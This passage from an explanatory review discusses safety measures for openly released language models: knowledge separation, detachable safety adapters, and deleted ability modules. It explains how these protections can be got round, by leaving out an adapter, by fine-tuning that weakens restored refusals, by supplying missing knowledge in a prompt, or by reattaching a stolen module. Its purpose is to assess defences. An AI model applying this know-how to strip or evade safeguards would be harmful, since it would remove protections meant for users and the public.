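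The evidence still has important gaps. Both groups measured how well the models predict text, and a higher prediction error doesn't necessarily prevent a model from completing a dangerous task. Neither tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Shilov and colleagues also point out that a user could supply the missing information in a prompt, and a capable model might then be able to use it.

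### Safeguards that can be detached

Anyone who controls a model's weights can leave out a safety adapter as easily as they can add one. Merging the adapter into the main weights doesn't make its effect permanent, because further fine-tuning may weaken the restored refusals just as it weakened the original ones.

How much this matters depends on who has the weights. In TRACE, Li and colleagues assume that a company runs the model on its own computers and that users can only send it requests. Users then can't remove the adapter, and the company can improve it without retraining the model. If people can download the weights, an adapter mainly helps those who want a safe model and might otherwise lose its protections by accident, and it does little to stop someone who wants a harmful one. Similarly, Arazzi and colleagues don't claim that NeWTral can stop a publisher who designs an adapter to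 resist the rewrite.

Deleting knowledge before releasing a model gives stronger protection, because the recipient has to find suitable data and train the ability back in. But a developer may want to keep the deleted module for trusted users, such as medical researchers. In GRAM, gradually raising a module's output from zero to its normal strength restored the ability to the level of an ordinary model and left general performance unchanged. Anyone who stole the module could therefore restore the ability without training, so the developer has to protect it as carefully as the full model.
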